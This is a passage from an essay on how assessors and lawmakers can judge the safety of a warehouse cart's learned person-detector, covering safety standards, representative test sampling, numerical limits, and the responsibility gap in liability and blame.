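| York guidance | Training data are "sufficiently representative" and cover all operating scenarios | An argument, with no number |

Under ISO 21448, the developers' own targets determine how much evidence they need. If the cart's makers tolerate one serious injury in 10 million encounters, they need about 30 million encounters without a serious injury, unless they can support the claim in other ways. Under the standard, they should also look for hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of yet. They can report how hard they searched, but not how many scenarios they missed.

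UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument that divides a general claim into narrower ones and gives evidence for each. The makers might claim that the cart rarely hits people because the classifier detects most of them and a laser scanner detects nearly all the rest. A reviewer should ask how often both miss the same person, because testing each one separately can't show this.

The York guidance calls for evidence that performance doesn't fall significantly between training and test data. This helps detect overfitting, but a classifier would easily pass if both sets came from the same bright warehouses. The separate requirement to cover all operating scenarios is therefore more important, but much harder to verify.

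Older machine-safety standards set numerical limits. ISO 13849-1 grades a machine's safety functions by their probability of a dangerous failure per hour, and its second-highest grade requires a probability below one in a million. That limit concerns hardware faults, such as a broken sensor. The classifier can miss a crouching worker even when the camera and computer are working perfectly, so a cart could meet the limit and still miss many people.

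### What an assessor could accept for the cart

Suppose the cart's makers present the test in 40 randomly chosen warehouses, which gave a miss rate of 2.2% to 4.2%. An assessor could check much of this evidence from records:

- A dated list of all 240 warehouses and a reproducible random draw can show that the makers didn't pick easy sites.
- Training records can show that none of the 40 supplied training pictures.
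- Light readings from other shifts can show whether dim light is about as common as in the sample, where it made up 20% of encounters.
- A second look at a random sample of the labelled clips can reveal how often the annotators overlooked people.

The same checks can show that data are not representative. An assessor would have needed only a few weeks of light readings to reject the cart's first test, which included far too few encounters in dim light.

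Other questions require judgement. All 240 warehouses belong to one company, so if the makers want to sell the cart more widely, the assessor has to decide how closely other companies' warehouses resemble them. The makers can't avoid that judgement just by stating a narrow operational design domain, because under the EU Machinery Regulation they must also plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse. If customers are likely to send carts into cold stores, where the lens fogs, the makers may have to prevent the carts from running there.

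The assessor must also judge whether workers will behave the same way around a driverless cart and which changes, such as new overalls, should trigger a new test. Both judgments are examples of the fallible background hypotheses that Marino and Tamburrini described, and the assessor cannot settle them from records of the original test.

The cart can be unsafe even when the test data are representative. With a miss rate of 3.2% and 200 encounters a day, the classifier misses about six people a day. An assessor could accept the test as sound and, because of its result, refuse to let the cart rely on the classifier alone.

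### Would a numerical limit be better?

A legislator could set a maximum miss rate or a minimum score on some measure of reliability. Research on image classifiers suggests that a single measure would be a poor choice. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes a Stanford study of more than 500 models that recognised animals, classified cancer images or identified land use. The researchers compared five measures:

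- accuracy on data like the training data;
- accuracy on slightly different data;
- the ability to recognise very different data;
- how well the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy;
- resistance to deliberately altered inputs.

Almost every change to the training improved only one of the measures. For example, adding edited copies of training pictures affected performance on slightly different data but did not clearly improve the model's ability to recognise very different data or the accuracy of its confidence. CSET warns that unmeasured properties, including performance in real use, might not improve either. The main exception was pre-training, in which developers first train a model on a broader task, which improved the other measures but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar data. None of the three tasks involved a robot, but the result is a good reason not to treat a better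 score on one measure as proof of general reliability.

CSET concludes that a single technical specification or test would be a mistake. Its findings support process-based rules, though it doesn't argue for them itself. Legislators can't foresee every condition that will make a learned rule fail, but they can require makers to search for such conditions, sample them properly and keep monitoring robots after release. Makers can also adapt a process to both surgical robots and warehouse carts. If the law set a fixed public test instead, makers would soon train their robots to pass it.

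A numerical limit without rules on sampling is also easy to evade. If the law allowed a 2% miss rate, the cart's makers could comply by testing only in bright light, where the classifier misses 1%. If the law instead set only rules on sampling, the makers could measure a 3.2% miss rate correctly, document it and still sell the cart. It would be better to require both a sound sampling procedure and a limit for the particular use, which the makers justify to an independent reviewer before they see the results.

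### The responsibility gap

Suppose the makers follow all these rules and the cart still injures somebody. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there might be nobody to hold responsible. Marino and Tamburrini set out his argument as follows:

1. Programmers, manufacturers and users may be unable to predict what a learning robot will do in normal use, and so can't choose their actions accordingly.
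2. None of them therefore has full control over the chain of events that leads from building and using the robot to the harm.
3. A person is responsible for something only if that person has control over it.
4. So none of them is responsible. Since nobody else can be, there is a "responsibility gap" that traditional concepts cannot bridge.

By control, Matthias meant that people know the relevant facts about what they are doing and can freely choose between suitable alternatives.

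Marino and Tamburrini reply that step 3 is a condition for moral responsibility, and that Matthias wrongly extends it to every kind of responsibility. Courts have long held people liable for harm they did not clearly control. Parents may have to pay for damage their children cause, and the same goes for pet owners and their animals, and factory owners and their workers. Producers bear some costs under the principle *ubi commoda, ibi incommoda* (whoever takes the benefits also takes the burdens). On this view, society has to decide which kinds of damage it will tolerate and who will pay, with advice from engineers and the wider groups affected.

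Producer liability is a better reply to Matthias than parental liability, because it can rest on profit alone. The parents in Marino and Tamburrini's example failed to educate or supervise a child adequately. They could have controlled that, so Matthias could accept that they are liable.

### Compensation without control

The reply works for compensation, because a company can plan to pay for injuries without predicting any particular one. Suppose a company runs 100 carts, each cart meets 200 people a day, and one in every 10 million encounters causes a serious injury. The carts will then injure about three people every four years. If each injury costs €300,000, the expected cost is about €2,200 per cart per year, which the company can insure against and include in the price.

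The makers may not know the true injury rate, and if it is ten times higher than estimated, the cost will be too. This uncertainty is a good reason to make them liable, because they profit from the cart and can do more than an injured worker to find and reduce the risk.

The details of the law can still leave injured people without compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. The injured person normally has to show that the product was defective, although courts can sometimes presume this when the technology is very complex. Manufacturers can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a country opts out of this defence. The defence could reopen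 a small part of Matthias's gap, but it wouldn't help manufacturers who could have found the defect by testing in dim light.

Records can help establish what happened. The Machinery Regulation requires some autonomous machines to record data on safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year. The rule is meant for national authorities checking whether a machine complies, so an injured worker would need another legal route to the records.

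### Blame without prediction

The reply does less to answer Matthias on moral blame, because Marino and Tamburrini leave open the possibility that nobody is morally responsible. But Step 1 of his argument is only about predicting what a robot will do in a particular situation. Makers who can't predict that can often still predict how frequently the robot will fail. If their tests show a 12% miss rate in dim light, they know the cart will fail to detect about one person in eight, though they don't know which people. If they sell it for dim warehouses with no other protection, they control that decision and know the relevant facts, so we can blame them for it even by Matthias's standard.

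Not knowing about a failure excuses a robot's makers only if they had no good reason to look for it. Makers who knew that customers worked at night but never tested in dim light are to blame for their ignorance. Once a kind of failure is known, as with the school bus failures that led to Waymo's recall, makers can't call the next failure of that kind unforeseeable.

Some failures will still be nobody's fault. The makers may have sampled carefully, reported the miss rate and added a second sensor, but an unusual reflection caused both sensors to fail. Blameless accidents also happen with machines that contain no learned rules, and the injured person can still receive compensation.

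Blame is hardest to assign when the relevant knowledge is split between people. Suppose a warehouse manager knows that new overalls are coming but doesn't know that clothing affects the classifier, while the makers know that clothing can matter but haven't heard about the overalls. If the manual told customers to report changes in workwear and the manager ignored it, much of the blame lies with the manager. If the manual didn't mention clothing, the makers are to blame for leaving out a warning they could easily have given.
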